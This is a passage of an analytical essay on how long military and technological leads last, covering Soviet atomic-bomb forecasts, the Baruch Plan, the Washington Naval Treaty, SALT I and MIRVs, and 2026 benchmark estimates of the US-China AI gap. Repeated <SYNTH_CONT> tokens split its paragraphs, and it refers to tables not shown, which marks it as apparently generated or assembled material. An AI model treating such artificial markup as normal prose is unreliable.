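The United States built the F-117 stealth aircraft to face the Soviet Union, but its rival had changed by the time China's J-20 entered service, more than 25 years after the Soviet Union dissolved. The F-117 was also secret until November 1988, so the United States could not have bargained with it openly during its first five years of service.

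### What Americans expected in 1945

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, gave three different estimates in the autumn of 1945 of how long the Soviet Union would need to build its own. The table compares some of the estimates that Gordin collected, and one from the CIA, with the actual date.

| Who | When | Estimate | Compared with August 1949 |
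|---|---|---|---|
| Groves | September 1945 | 7–10 years at a normal peacetime pace | 3–6 years too late |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 6 years | 26 months too late |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15–20 years in complete secrecy | 11–16 years too late |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | 2 years | 20 months too early |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | March 1946 | 5 years | 19 months too late |
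| CIA | July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953 | About 4 years too late |

According to Houghton's *Industrial Hubris* (2014), President Truman thought the Soviet Union would never build an atomic bomb. The chemist Irving Langmuir, who had visited the Soviet Union in 1945, guessed it would take three years, which was nearly right. *Time*'s *World War III Preview* reported Langmuir's guess and said Groves had told senators it would take 20 to 60 years, a longer range than in the testimony Gordin quotes.

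Gordin found that people with more secret information tended to give longer estimates of how long the Soviet Union would take to build an atomic bomb. Groves, for example, knew that an Anglo-American trust had bought up 97% of the world's known uranium. The shortage slowed the Soviet programme, but less than he expected. He also had a low opinion of Soviet engineers, and did not foresee that Stalin would put the bomb ahead of his people's needs while the economy was in ruins.

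The CIA also overestimated how long the Soviet Union would take to build an atomic bomb, despite having better evidence. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes analysts who relied on prewar geological surveys and missed usable uranium deposits in the Urals. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of purified calcium a month, when total American production was three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure could be used to extract uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts reasoned that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore for this and kept their lower figure. They last repeated their mid-1953 estimate for the first Soviet bomb on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested one.

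They had also based their timetable on the American programme, which left out the help the Soviet Union got from spies, from German scientists, and from knowing that a bomb would work. As Time's *Striking Twelve* points out, the Soviet Union also had the Smyth Report, the American government's own account of how to make a bomb, published in August 1945.

Many people who forecast when the Soviet Union would have the bomb never said whether they meant understanding the physics, running a reactor, testing a weapon or owning a stockpile. Gordin argues that this vagueness let people with different reasons agree that the bomb was five years away, and still say five years in 1947 and 1949. The CIA was more careful in its first estimate, in October 1946, which put the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953 and a stockpile by 1956.

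### Planning with a wrong estimate

An error of two years would have been enough to ruin a negotiating plan. Take the first two invented agreements used earlier to illustrate the inequality, a treaty started from nothing that takes 60 months and a prepared one that takes 18, and suppose the United States had opened talks on each in January 1946. The 60-month treaty would have been working by January 1951. That is before the date Szilard expected and before the one Bethe and Seitz expected, so a planner who trusted the physicists would have thought it safe. It would in fact have come 17 months after the Soviet test. The 18-month agreement would have been working by July 1947, in time even for Vandenberg's date. (The actual American proposal, the Baruch Plan, came in June 1946.)

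In July 1948, the CIA's estimate implied that the US atomic monopoly would last another 60 months, but it lasted only 13. If talks had begun that month, even the prepared agreement would have come five months after the monopoly ended.

Estimates that are too short can also cause problems. A government that believed Vandenberg's estimate might have conceded more than necessary to get a treaty signed quickly, or decided that no treaty could be finished in time and not tried. If it had signed early, it would at least have had an agreement. Planning for the short end of the range is safer, but even the short end can be too long. In October 1945 Groves gave the House of Representatives an estimate of 5 to 20 years, and even five years was more than a year too long.

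The leader may not know that its lead has ended. Truman announced the 1949 Soviet test within a month, but only because the United States had detected it. The Soviet government said nothing at first because it feared an attack before it had a stockpile. In November 1947, by contrast, the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had hinted that the bomb was no longer a secret, which suited Moscow because it might deter an American strike. A rival can therefore weaken the leader's offer with a bluff, as long as the leader cannot disprove it.

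### When the rival starts, and what it has to change

The length of a lead depends on when the rival starts work as well as how fast it works. Germany began building the Nassau seven months after the Dreadnought entered service, and took 27 months. The Soviet Union made the bomb an all-out priority only after Hiroshima and then took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project's three and a half. Gordin notes that no country has built one faster since. China took about 20 years to develop the J-20, roughly as long as the United States took to develop the F-22, but it started in the late 1990s, several years before the F-22 entered service. If China had waited until the F-22 was in service and worked at the same pace, the gap would have been about 20 years instead of 12.

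In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz explains why some military leads last longer than others. To adopt a new weapon, a state needs enough money to buy or build it, and armed forces able to change how they recruit, train and fight. Expensive innovations spread to fewer states, and those that disrupt existing military habits spread more slowly. Horowitz writes that a state that cannot adopt an innovation can instead counter it, find allies or move towards neutrality.

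This fits the shorter leads fairly well. Germany already had a battle fleet, with crews and admirals much like those a dreadnought needed. Chlorine was an ordinary industrial chemical. The atomic bomb was extremely expensive, but the Soviet Union could load it onto bombers it already flew.

Horowitz's account is less useful for predicting how long a lead will last, because organisational capacity is hard to measure before a state has succeeded or failed, and easy to infer from the result afterwards. Critics made a related complaint about his study of suicide bombing, which used a terrorist group's age to measure its flexibility. They argued that size would be a better measure. Horowitz also assumed that hardware itself is not difficult to copy, and Andrea and Mauro Gilli think he and most of his field are wrong about this.

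### Why complex weapons are hard to copy

According to Gilli and Gilli, copying was easy around 1900 because a weapon's workings were visible and civilian factories could make most of it. Rolls-Royce moved from cars to a reliable aircraft engine within a year. Combat aircraft have since become far more complex, going from hundreds of components in the 1930s to tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 today. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million. With so many parts, each can interfere with the others, and tiny faults matter. Three screws protruding less than an eighth of an inch from the surface can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

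An imitator faces two obstacles. It must build an industrial base before it can use what it learns, and it lacks the tacit knowledge that engineers acquire by doing the work and cannot fully write down. That knowledge is spread across many engineers. More than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a defector could bring only a fragment of it.

The best evidence for tacit knowledge is that a country can lose the ability to make something it once made. In the 1990s and again in 2005, the United States failed to remake Fogbank, a material used in its nuclear warheads, because few records survived and most of the people who had made it were gone. Recovering the skill took ten years and more than $90 million.

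Espionage helps less than people expect when these obstacles are large. Chinese hackers took some 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters, and China also obtained the wreck of an F-117 shot down over Serbia in 1999. It then spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, and as of 2018 its engineers still could not explain why their new engine kept failing. Gilli and Gilli estimate that China saved only 14–20% of the F-22's price on each J-20. The price estimates they quote, $100–120 million for the J-20 and about $143 million for the F-22, imply a saving of 16–30%, which is still small for a country that had the designs.

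By contrast, Ord (2022) judges Soviet spying on the atomic bomb a dramatic success. Soviet physicists could understand the stolen information, and Stalin could supply the factories. But even with a stolen design, the Soviet Union did not build its bomb faster than the Americans had, so spying may only have prevented a much longer delay.

### Objections to the complexity argument

Gilli and Gilli base their argument on two examples, Germany and China. Germany started from a stronger position, although they say both countries began with weak industries in the relevant field. Germany's Krupp works made armour as good as British plate that was a third thicker, and German chemists made better propellant. China in the 1990s could assemble foreign fighters, but its own experience was with Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Some of the difference between Germany's three years and China's twenty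 is due to these starting points, but two cases are too few to show how much.

In *Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military Technological Superiority* (Gady 2019), Andrea and Mauro Gilli said their most common critics were political scientists who believe that a determined government will find a way. Mauro Gilli replied that some skills take decades to develop however determined the government is, and cited the money China had already spent on engines. The Soviet bomb supports the critics, because Groves's forecast was wrong partly because he underrated Stalin's determination. Determination may matter more when the remaining work is building factories than when it is finding thousands of small faults.

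Robert Farley argued in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that if complexity were enough to protect a lead, governments would not need export controls or anti-proliferation treaties, and that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade. One of their own examples supports him, because it shows that a lead that depends on a tool can end when someone sells the tool. They describe how a spy ring gave the Soviet Union the secret of quiet American submarine propellers, which Soviet machine tools were too crude to make. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union bought suitable machines from Toshiba in Japan and Kongsberg in Norway, in breach of Western export rules.

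Gilli and Gilli's evidence on China also ends in early 2019, and the J-20's early faults may not have lasted. That June CNAS (2019), an American defence think tank, noted that the Soviet Union never matched American military technology but that the same might not be true of China. The Star's *How China is beating the US in new weapons race* (2026) reports that China keeps introducing advanced systems on an estimated $20–50 billion a year of military research, against about $140 billion in the United States. The Chinese figure is an outside guess, and a wide range of new systems does not prove that any of them matches its American counterpart. Still, the report makes it harder to argue that catching up must cost as much as leading. Gilli and Gilli argued only that China could not catch up cheaply and quickly by copying, not that it was bound to fail.

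A rival can also make a lead less valuable without copying the technology. Gady pointed out that an anti-ship missile costs from a few hundred thousand dollars to a little over a million, while the newest American aircraft carrier cost more than $13 billion. Mauro Gilli answered that China was building carriers and fighters anyway, so it cannot think missiles are enough. That is a fair reply about which country is stronger, but the missiles would still make a leader's carriers worth less in a negotiation.

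### The leads missing from the list

The seven leads in the table are famous partly because they lasted. Historians seldom write about a weapon that a rival copied in six months, and its inventor may never have regarded it as a lead. Nobody knows how many short leads have been forgotten, but adding seven that lasted under a year would lower the median from 49 months to less than 16.

The list is also weighted towards the United States, which held six of the seven leads. Adding Soviet leads would shorten the typical gap. Besides launching Sputnik first, the Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile in August 1957, 15 months before an American one covered its full range. The United States was rich and alarmed enough to respond fast in both cases, so the length of those leads depended as much on the rival as on the technology.

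A lead may also have lasted a long time because the rival was not trying to close it. The Soviet Union put its money into air defences and missiles, and then collapsed, so the 34 years between the F-117 and the J-20 do not measure how long a determined rival would have needed. A better estimate would start from a list of innovations chosen without regard to what became of them. It would record whether a rival tried to copy each one, when the rival began, and when it succeeded or gave up.

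## Negotiations held while one side was ahead

Countries have seldom negotiated with a rival over a weapon in which they were ahead. The United States did so over battleships in 1921 and atomic bombs in 1946. During the SALT I talks, it was ahead in putting several warheads on one missile, but it kept that technology out of the agreement. The United States also negotiated Intelsat's interim terms while it was ahead in communications satellites, but it did so with its allies.

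### The Baruch Plan

In September 1944, ten months before the first atomic test, the government's scientific advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant wrote that the American and British lead in atomic weapons would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They wanted an international agreement to prevent secret research and surprise attacks. The first Soviet test came almost five years after their memo, so they underestimated how long the lead would last.

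The secretary of state, James Byrnes, at first expected the bomb to help him in negotiations with the Soviet Union. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), he turned to cooperation late in 1945, once he realised the bomb was not helping. That December Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly created it the next month.

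In March 1946 consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer gave the State Department a plan, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They thought inspectors alone could not prevent cheating, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. The authority would spread the plants among several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the agreement collapsed. The United States would in effect have exchanged its lead for a rough balance.

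Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the commission, made the terms stricter before he presented them on 14 June 1946. He wanted "condign" (fitting) punishments for any violation, with no veto for the permanent members of the Security Council. In the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he argued that punishment had to be fast because a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. Zaidi and Dafoe say the punishments could have included atomic attack. Other delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. The clause was probably not worth the quarrel, since the threat of war was the only real sanction against a great power, with or without a vote.

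The order of the stages in the Baruch Plan favored the United States. The international authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium, so the Soviet Union would have to reveal its deposits early. The United States would release further atomic information once governments had ratified the treaty, and would hand over control of its atomic plants step by step. It would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the whole system was working and the punishments for violations were in place. Baruch gave no dates for these stages. Zaidi and Dafoe call the arrangement a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have abandoned the process partway through with little loss.

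In reply, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order on 19 June. Governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. The United States would have had to disarm before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb. American leaders would not do that while they were demobilising their army and Soviet troops remained in Europe.

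The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A newspaper report from the meeting dates the vote to 30 December 1946 (Kihss 1946), while OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, gives the 31st. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, so the vote did not decide whether it would be adopted. Discussion continued into 1948, but OSTI considers the plan dead by early 1947.

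### Why Stalin preferred his own bomb

Stalin had started a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. In October 1946 his foreign minister, Molotov, told the General Assembly that the plan was meant to preserve the American monopoly, and warned that other countries might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else". The Americans replied that the Soviet proposals did not provide for international control. A scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation had made the same complaint, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies.

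The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which describes the cables between Stalin and Molotov, cautions against treating the Soviet counterproposal as movement towards a deal. Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its atomic monopoly, and a coherent counterproposal served that purpose whether or not he wanted an agreement. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. The monopoly also put less pressure on Stalin than its length suggests, because the United States had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947.

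Historians disagree about whether any other offer could have succeeded. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The two governments distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world, and by the middle of 1946 both were negotiating mainly for propaganda. At least one historian whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, Shane Maddock, thinks Baruch designed the plan as a propaganda ploy. Zaidi and Dafoe give other possible motives for his changes, such as limiting the risk to the United States if the Soviet Union broke its word, and they think the March report was a sincere attempt at a workable plan.

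If the hardened terms caused the refusal, a fairer offer might have done better. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals will not regard any proposal that locks in one country's advantage as fair. But Gromyko's account implies that no terms would have persuaded Stalin. His account is weak evidence, since he had delivered the Soviet refusal himself and had reason to present it as inevitable, but Stalin's crash programme also suggests that a fairer offer would have failed.

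The offer may instead have come too late. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin negotiating before anyone had used it. They did not, and nobody can know how Stalin would have responded. To agree, he would still have had to believe that the United States would share a weapon it had nearly finished.

The end of the American monopoly did not cause the Baruch Plan to fail. The commission voted in December 1946, 32 months before the Soviet test of 1949, and by then both governments had stopped expecting an agreement. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* instead describes haggling that lasted until the test ended the chance of a central atomic authority. If Stalin had accepted the plan in December 1946, time might still have become a problem. The quickest missile treaties took 16 months to get from the last large obstacle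 to entry into force. At that pace, the authority would have had another 16 months before the Soviet test to survey the world's uranium and take over the plants. It would have had longer only if the Soviet Union had really stopped its own programme in the meantime.

### The Washington Naval Conference

In 1916 Congress authorised ten battleships and six battlecruisers, but shipyards started only one of them before the First World War ended, and most were still unfinished in 1921. Britain had the largest navy in the world, but many of its ships were old. The United States was ahead only in ships under construction, which would have given it the most powerful modern battle fleet by the mid-1920s if it had finished them.

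The United States was not certain to keep building warships. Voters wanted lower taxes and no more wars, and Congress was increasingly reluctant to pay for the ships. The other naval powers had even less money. Britain was in debt to the United States after the First World War, and the navy took about a third of the Japanese government's budget. In July 1921 President Harding invited the main naval powers to a conference, which opened in Washington on 12 November.

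On the first day of the Washington Naval Conference in 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the delegates by naming the ships he wanted each country to scrap. The United States, Britain and Japan would together give up about 1.9 million tons of battleships and battlecruisers, built or planned. About 45% of that tonnage was American, including nearly all of the unfinished ships. The three navies would then have a ratio of 5:5:3, and none would start a new battleship for ten years.

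Britain accepted equality with a country that could soon have overtaken it. The Japanese wanted 70% of the American tonnage, which their naval staff considered the minimum for defending Japan, and Hughes was offering 60%. The Americans also had the advantage of a small codebreaking office under Herbert Yardley, which was reading the telegrams between Tokyo and its delegation. A message from late November showed that Tokyo would accept 60% if it had to, provided the other powers did not strengthen their Pacific bases. Hughes held to his figure, and in December the Japanese accepted it on that condition. He might have held firm without the telegrams, so it is hard to say how much they helped him, but they removed the uncertainty that makes negotiators hold out in Fearon's second model.

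Hughes also compromised by letting Japan keep the *Mutsu*, a new battleship he had wanted scrapped. In return, the United States could finish two of its own and Britain could build two. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, had reason to settle because the United States could outbuild Japan several times over, and a building race would probably have left Japan with less than 60%.

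Five governments, including France and Italy, signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922, 86 days after the conference opened. The treaty contained no inspections, and the negotiators spent no time arguing about them. A battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign naval officers and newspapers could watch, so navies could not hide one, though they later understated the weight of some ships. Governments also had to notify one another when they began a replacement.

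The treaty took effect on 17 August 1923, after France became the last country to ratify it. Under the counting rule for treaties, the process took four months from invitation to talks, three months of talks, and 18 months from signature to entry into force. The long wait for entry into force did less harm than it would have if building had continued. The US Navy, for example, struck the unfinished battleship *Washington* from its list two days after the signing and sank it as a target in 1924.

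The terms lasted until the end of 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it would leave. By then Japanese naval officers who had always resented the ratio had become much more powerful. The conference had also failed to agree on how many cruisers, destroyers and submarines each navy could have, and the powers soon began competing in cruisers. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to stop them, and they agreed on limits only in London in 1930.

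### Why SALT I left out multiple warheads

A missile with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs, releases several warheads that fly to different targets. The United States began testing these missiles in August 1968 and deployed the first ones in June 1970. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016) instead dates the deployment to 1971 or 1972. The Soviet Union began testing its own in the summer of 1973 and deployed them in 1974. The American lead in deployment therefore lasted about four years, or two to three by Kieninger's dates, and the lead in testing lasted about five.

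The Nixon administration wanted MIRVs because they were a cheap way to add firepower without building more missiles, and because the extra warheads could overwhelm the missile defences around Moscow. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, proposed in 1969 that both sides stop where they were, with no more missiles, no missile defences and no MIRVs. He warned that leaving some weapons unlimited would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Nixon did not let him present the idea to the Soviet delegation.

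A ban on multiple-warhead missiles would have been easiest to verify before the Americans finished testing. Satellites and radar could detect a test flight, but nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile in a silo carried. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven tests of its land-based version and planned 21 more over the following year. Senator Edward Brooke had asked Nixon that April to propose that both countries stop testing, but Kissinger advised against it, arguing that it would limit the president's options. When the Americans completed their tests in the summer of 1970, the Soviet Union had not flown any. A test ban would then have prevented only the Soviet Union from developing the missiles, so the chance for a ban that could be verified by satellite had passed.

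The Senate voted 72 to 6 in April 1970 for Brooke's resolution urging both sides to suspend deployment of new weapons. The administration then offered a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, but not on producing them, and insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union proposed banning production and deployment but not testing, without inspections. The American proposal would have let the United States stockpile warheads it had already tested, and the Soviet proposal would have let the Soviet Union catch up in testing. Kieninger concludes that Kissinger chose terms he knew Moscow would reject, in order to satisfy Congress. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, gave a similar account in his memoirs. The analyst Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), adds that the Americans wanted early warning radars dismantled.

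Nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a reasonable offer. Its delegates did not raise MIRVs in the first round of talks, and Kissinger later complained that they had ignored American hints. Smith thought they might have been waiting for Congress and public opinion to force the subject onto the agenda. The Soviet government was behind, and may also have wanted to remain free to develop MIRVs of its own.

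Nixon's officials believed they had limited Soviet forces without giving up anything they valued. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a repost of talking points from May 1972, tells supporters that the agreement interrupts Soviet programmes and leaves American work on MIRVs unaffected. The United States was then expected to have about 5,900 missile warheads to the Soviet Union's 3,700. In June, Kissinger assured senators that the lead in warheads would last for the agreement's five years even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs.

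### What the lead was worth afterwards

By the spring of 1973 Kissinger was worried that Soviet MIRVs might eventually destroy American missiles in their silos, because Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more or heavier warheads. In May he asked Brezhnev to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept the ones it had, and Brezhnev refused. Kissinger told a colleague that August that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In March 1974 he proposed to let the Soviet Union have more missiles if the United States could have more MIRVs, but Brezhnev again insisted on equal limits.

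Kieninger writes that the United States by then had no bargaining chip left, and that Kissinger considered giving up a new bomber or submarine programme to get one. The Vladivostok agreement of November 1974 set the same ceiling on MIRVed launchers for both countries, at a level neither had yet reached. The Soviet Union then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. According to Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions*, the two countries added 12,000 warheads in the decade after SALT I.

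Kissinger told reporters at Vladivostok that he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970. In 1979 he told the Senate that both countries would have been better off without MIRVs. William Hyland, who had worked on his staff, wrote in 1987 that leaving MIRVs unlimited had damaged American security. Krepon thinks Kissinger probably foresaw the problem, because he described the danger to American silos in a July 1970 memo to Nixon. *Kissinger the Revisionist*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, complains that Kissinger ignored the Senate when it told him that the talks must deal with MIRVs.

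Kissinger's defence is that MIRVs balanced the 200 to 300 missiles the Soviet Union was adding each year. That would be a better reason to refuse a ban on MIRVs alone than to refuse Smith's proposal, which would also have stopped the Soviet build-up, unless Moscow was certain to reject it. Nixon never found out whether Moscow would have accepted. He put little value on arms control for its own sake, and SALT I was useful to him mainly because Congress would not pay for a faster arms race.

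The administration may have expected the American lead to last longer than it did. In 1969 Smith's agency predicted that by 1978 the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its largest missiles, and it used the figure to argue for a ban. The date suggested a longer lead than the United States had, although the agency was not predicting when the first deployment would come.

### Time, willingness and expectation

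| Case | American lead | Talks | Lead remaining when talks ended | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | July 1945 to August 1949 | June to December 1946 | 32 months | No agreement |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Building programme authorised in 1916, mostly begun after the war | November 1921 to February 1922 | Given up by treaty | In force August 1923 |
| MIRVs in SALT I | June 1970 to 1974 | November 1969 to May 1972 | About 2 years | Left out of the agreement |

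None of these talks ran out of time, although American officials in 1969 missed the best time to verify a MIRV ban. The outcomes depended more on whether the United States wanted to trade. Hughes offered to scrap ships on the first day. Baruch offered to give up bombs at the end of a process with no set dates, and Nixon did not want to give up MIRVs at all. Hughes also had a reason not to wait, since Congress might not have paid to complete the unfinished ships and he could have had less to offer later.

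The rivals also had different expectations of what would happen without a treaty. Katō thought that Japan would fall further behind, so he considered 60% a good ratio. Stalin was already developing a bomb, and Soviet engineers were later working on MIRVs, so a ban in either case would have stopped the Soviets as they were closing the gap. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a rival that expects parity accepts poor terms only if waiting would do it serious harm. It also helps explain why the naval lead produced a favourable ratio and the atomic monopoly produced no concessions, even though the atomic bomb was a far more frightening weapon.

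Three cases are too few to test either explanation. The naval talks had a willing leader, a pessimistic rival, tight budgets, intercepted telegrams and weapons that anyone could count. Any one of these might have been enough to produce a treaty, or all of them might have been necessary. The leader was the United States every time, and in 1946 the Soviet decision was largely Stalin's. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the Baruch Plan in detail, treat it as a single observation whose outcome one large shock might have changed. None of the three cases had both a leader eager to trade and a rival confident of catching up, a combination Aschenbrenner's proposal would probably face if China expected to have its own systems soon.

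## How long leads in AI last

Whether China expects to have its own systems soon depends partly on how far behind it is now. Estimates published in 2026 range from a few weeks to about nine months. They differ because researchers used different tests and sometimes measured different leads.

### Turning scores into months

Evaluators test AI models on sets of tasks called benchmarks and record how many each model solves. A lead begins when a developer releases the first model to reach a given score, and ends when a rival releases one that matches that score. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, took first place with a score of 150.0. The table uses Epoch's scores and release dates to show when three rivals caught up.

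| Rival | First model to match GPT-5 | Score | Released | Days after GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 18 November 2025 | 103 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.3 | 5 February 2026 | 182 |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 20 April 2026 | 256 |

OpenAI therefore led Google by a little over three months and Moonshot by more than eight. These figures are sensitive to tiny differences in score. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, scored 149.9, a tenth of a point short of GPT-5. That gap is far smaller than Epoch's uncertainty range for GPT-5, which runs from about 146 to 158. Counting Opus 4.5 as a match would cut OpenAI's lead over Anthropic from 182 days to 109.

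Epoch's headline figures measure how long ago the best model was only as good as the follower's model is today. On 20 April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had passed GPT-5 but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The best model was last at that level the day before Gemini 3 Pro's release, so Moonshot's lag was 153 days. Counting from GPT-5's release instead gives 256 days, because it includes the 103 days GPT-5 spent in first place. A government that wants to bargain with a capability should use the longer figure, because it counts from the day the capability first existed.

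The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), borrows a method from exam marking. It treats models as students and tasks as questions, and assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

**p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))**

CAISI uses test results to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty, then looks for the older American model closest in ability to the Chinese one. On its scale, a model's odds of solving a task triple with every 200 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 would therefore solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. DeepSeek's model was closest in ability to GPT-5. By this measure, it was about eight months behind.

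### One model, five lags

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and several groups tested it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers its general ability and its skill at cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers only its cyber skills. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Intelligence Index, a composite score from the company Artificial Analysis.

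| Test | GLM-5.2 was about level with | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own account, coding | Claude Opus 4.7 or slightly better (April 2026) | 2 or less |
| Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 |
| Cyber skills (CAISI, AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 |
| General ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 |
| Simulated attacks on a network (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 |

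The shortest estimates of a model's lag come from its developer. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, was two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose and eight months behind on CAISI's. Developers can train for public benchmarks, and Epoch notes that open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, tend to do worse on private ones. CAISI's suite includes a private test, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on it and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80%. The same two models scored 98.6% and 99.5% on a public test of school mathematics, which was too easy to show the gap between them.

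### One company over another

By Epoch's count, the top score changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median stay in first place was about seven weeks. After GPT-5, for example, Google took first place in November 2025, and OpenAI regained it 23 days later. Google took it again after another 70 days, and OpenAI regained it within two weeks. OpenAI's December lead was less than one point, well inside the margin of error.

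The seven-week stay at the top mostly reflects when each company was ready to release a model, not how long a rival needs to catch up. OpenAI cannot have built GPT-5.4 in the two weeks after Google's release. Time at the top can also be much longer than the time needed to catch up. American companies have held first place since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, because they kept releasing better models. During those three years, Chinese companies matched one American model after another, usually within months.

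Turnover among the leading companies also matters little to a government. If Google overtakes OpenAI, the United States is still ahead. The change would matter if Washington were relying on one company's model for leverage in negotiations.

### American over Chinese models

In May 2026 CAISI said the best American models tended to lead the best Chinese ones by roughly eight months. Its July result for GLM-5.2 implies a lead of about six months. Then on 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat the newest American models in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thought the model had overturned the belief that Chinese models lag by six to eight months.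 On the Intelligence Index, Kimi K3 trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 had come out in June, so by that measure Moonshot was less than seven weeks behind.

A week later, British and American officials tested Kimi K3's cyber skills and found a large gap between it and the leading American models. Kimi K3 captured 32% of the available points on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder. They gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes did not estimate the gap in months.

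Estimates have kept diverging since then. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a calculation by Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence that the gap on LiveBench, a public benchmark, had shrunk from 15% early in the year to 3% in October, when the American score was 83.4 and the Chinese score 81.1. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the best Chinese model at 47 on the Intelligence Index and the best American one at 65. It estimated that the gap could grow to nine months, but did not explain how it reached that figure. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests since the summer, so the November scores cannot be compared with the summer ones.

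The government tests are the better guide. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, ran every model under the same limits, and included tasks the developers had not seen. It is part of the department that writes American export controls, so it may have some interest in finding that China is behind. But the British institute got similar results on cyber skills. Six to eight months is a reasonable estimate of the American lead in general ability in the first half of 2026. Nobody has published a comparable figure for Kimi K3 or its successor.

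### Closed over open-weight models

American companies keep the weights of their best models private, while most leading Chinese companies publish theirs. Open-weight models therefore trail the best models by about as much as Chinese models do, and reports often use one lag in place of the other.

| Published | What it measures | Open-weight lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Many benchmarks, since January 2023 | 3 |
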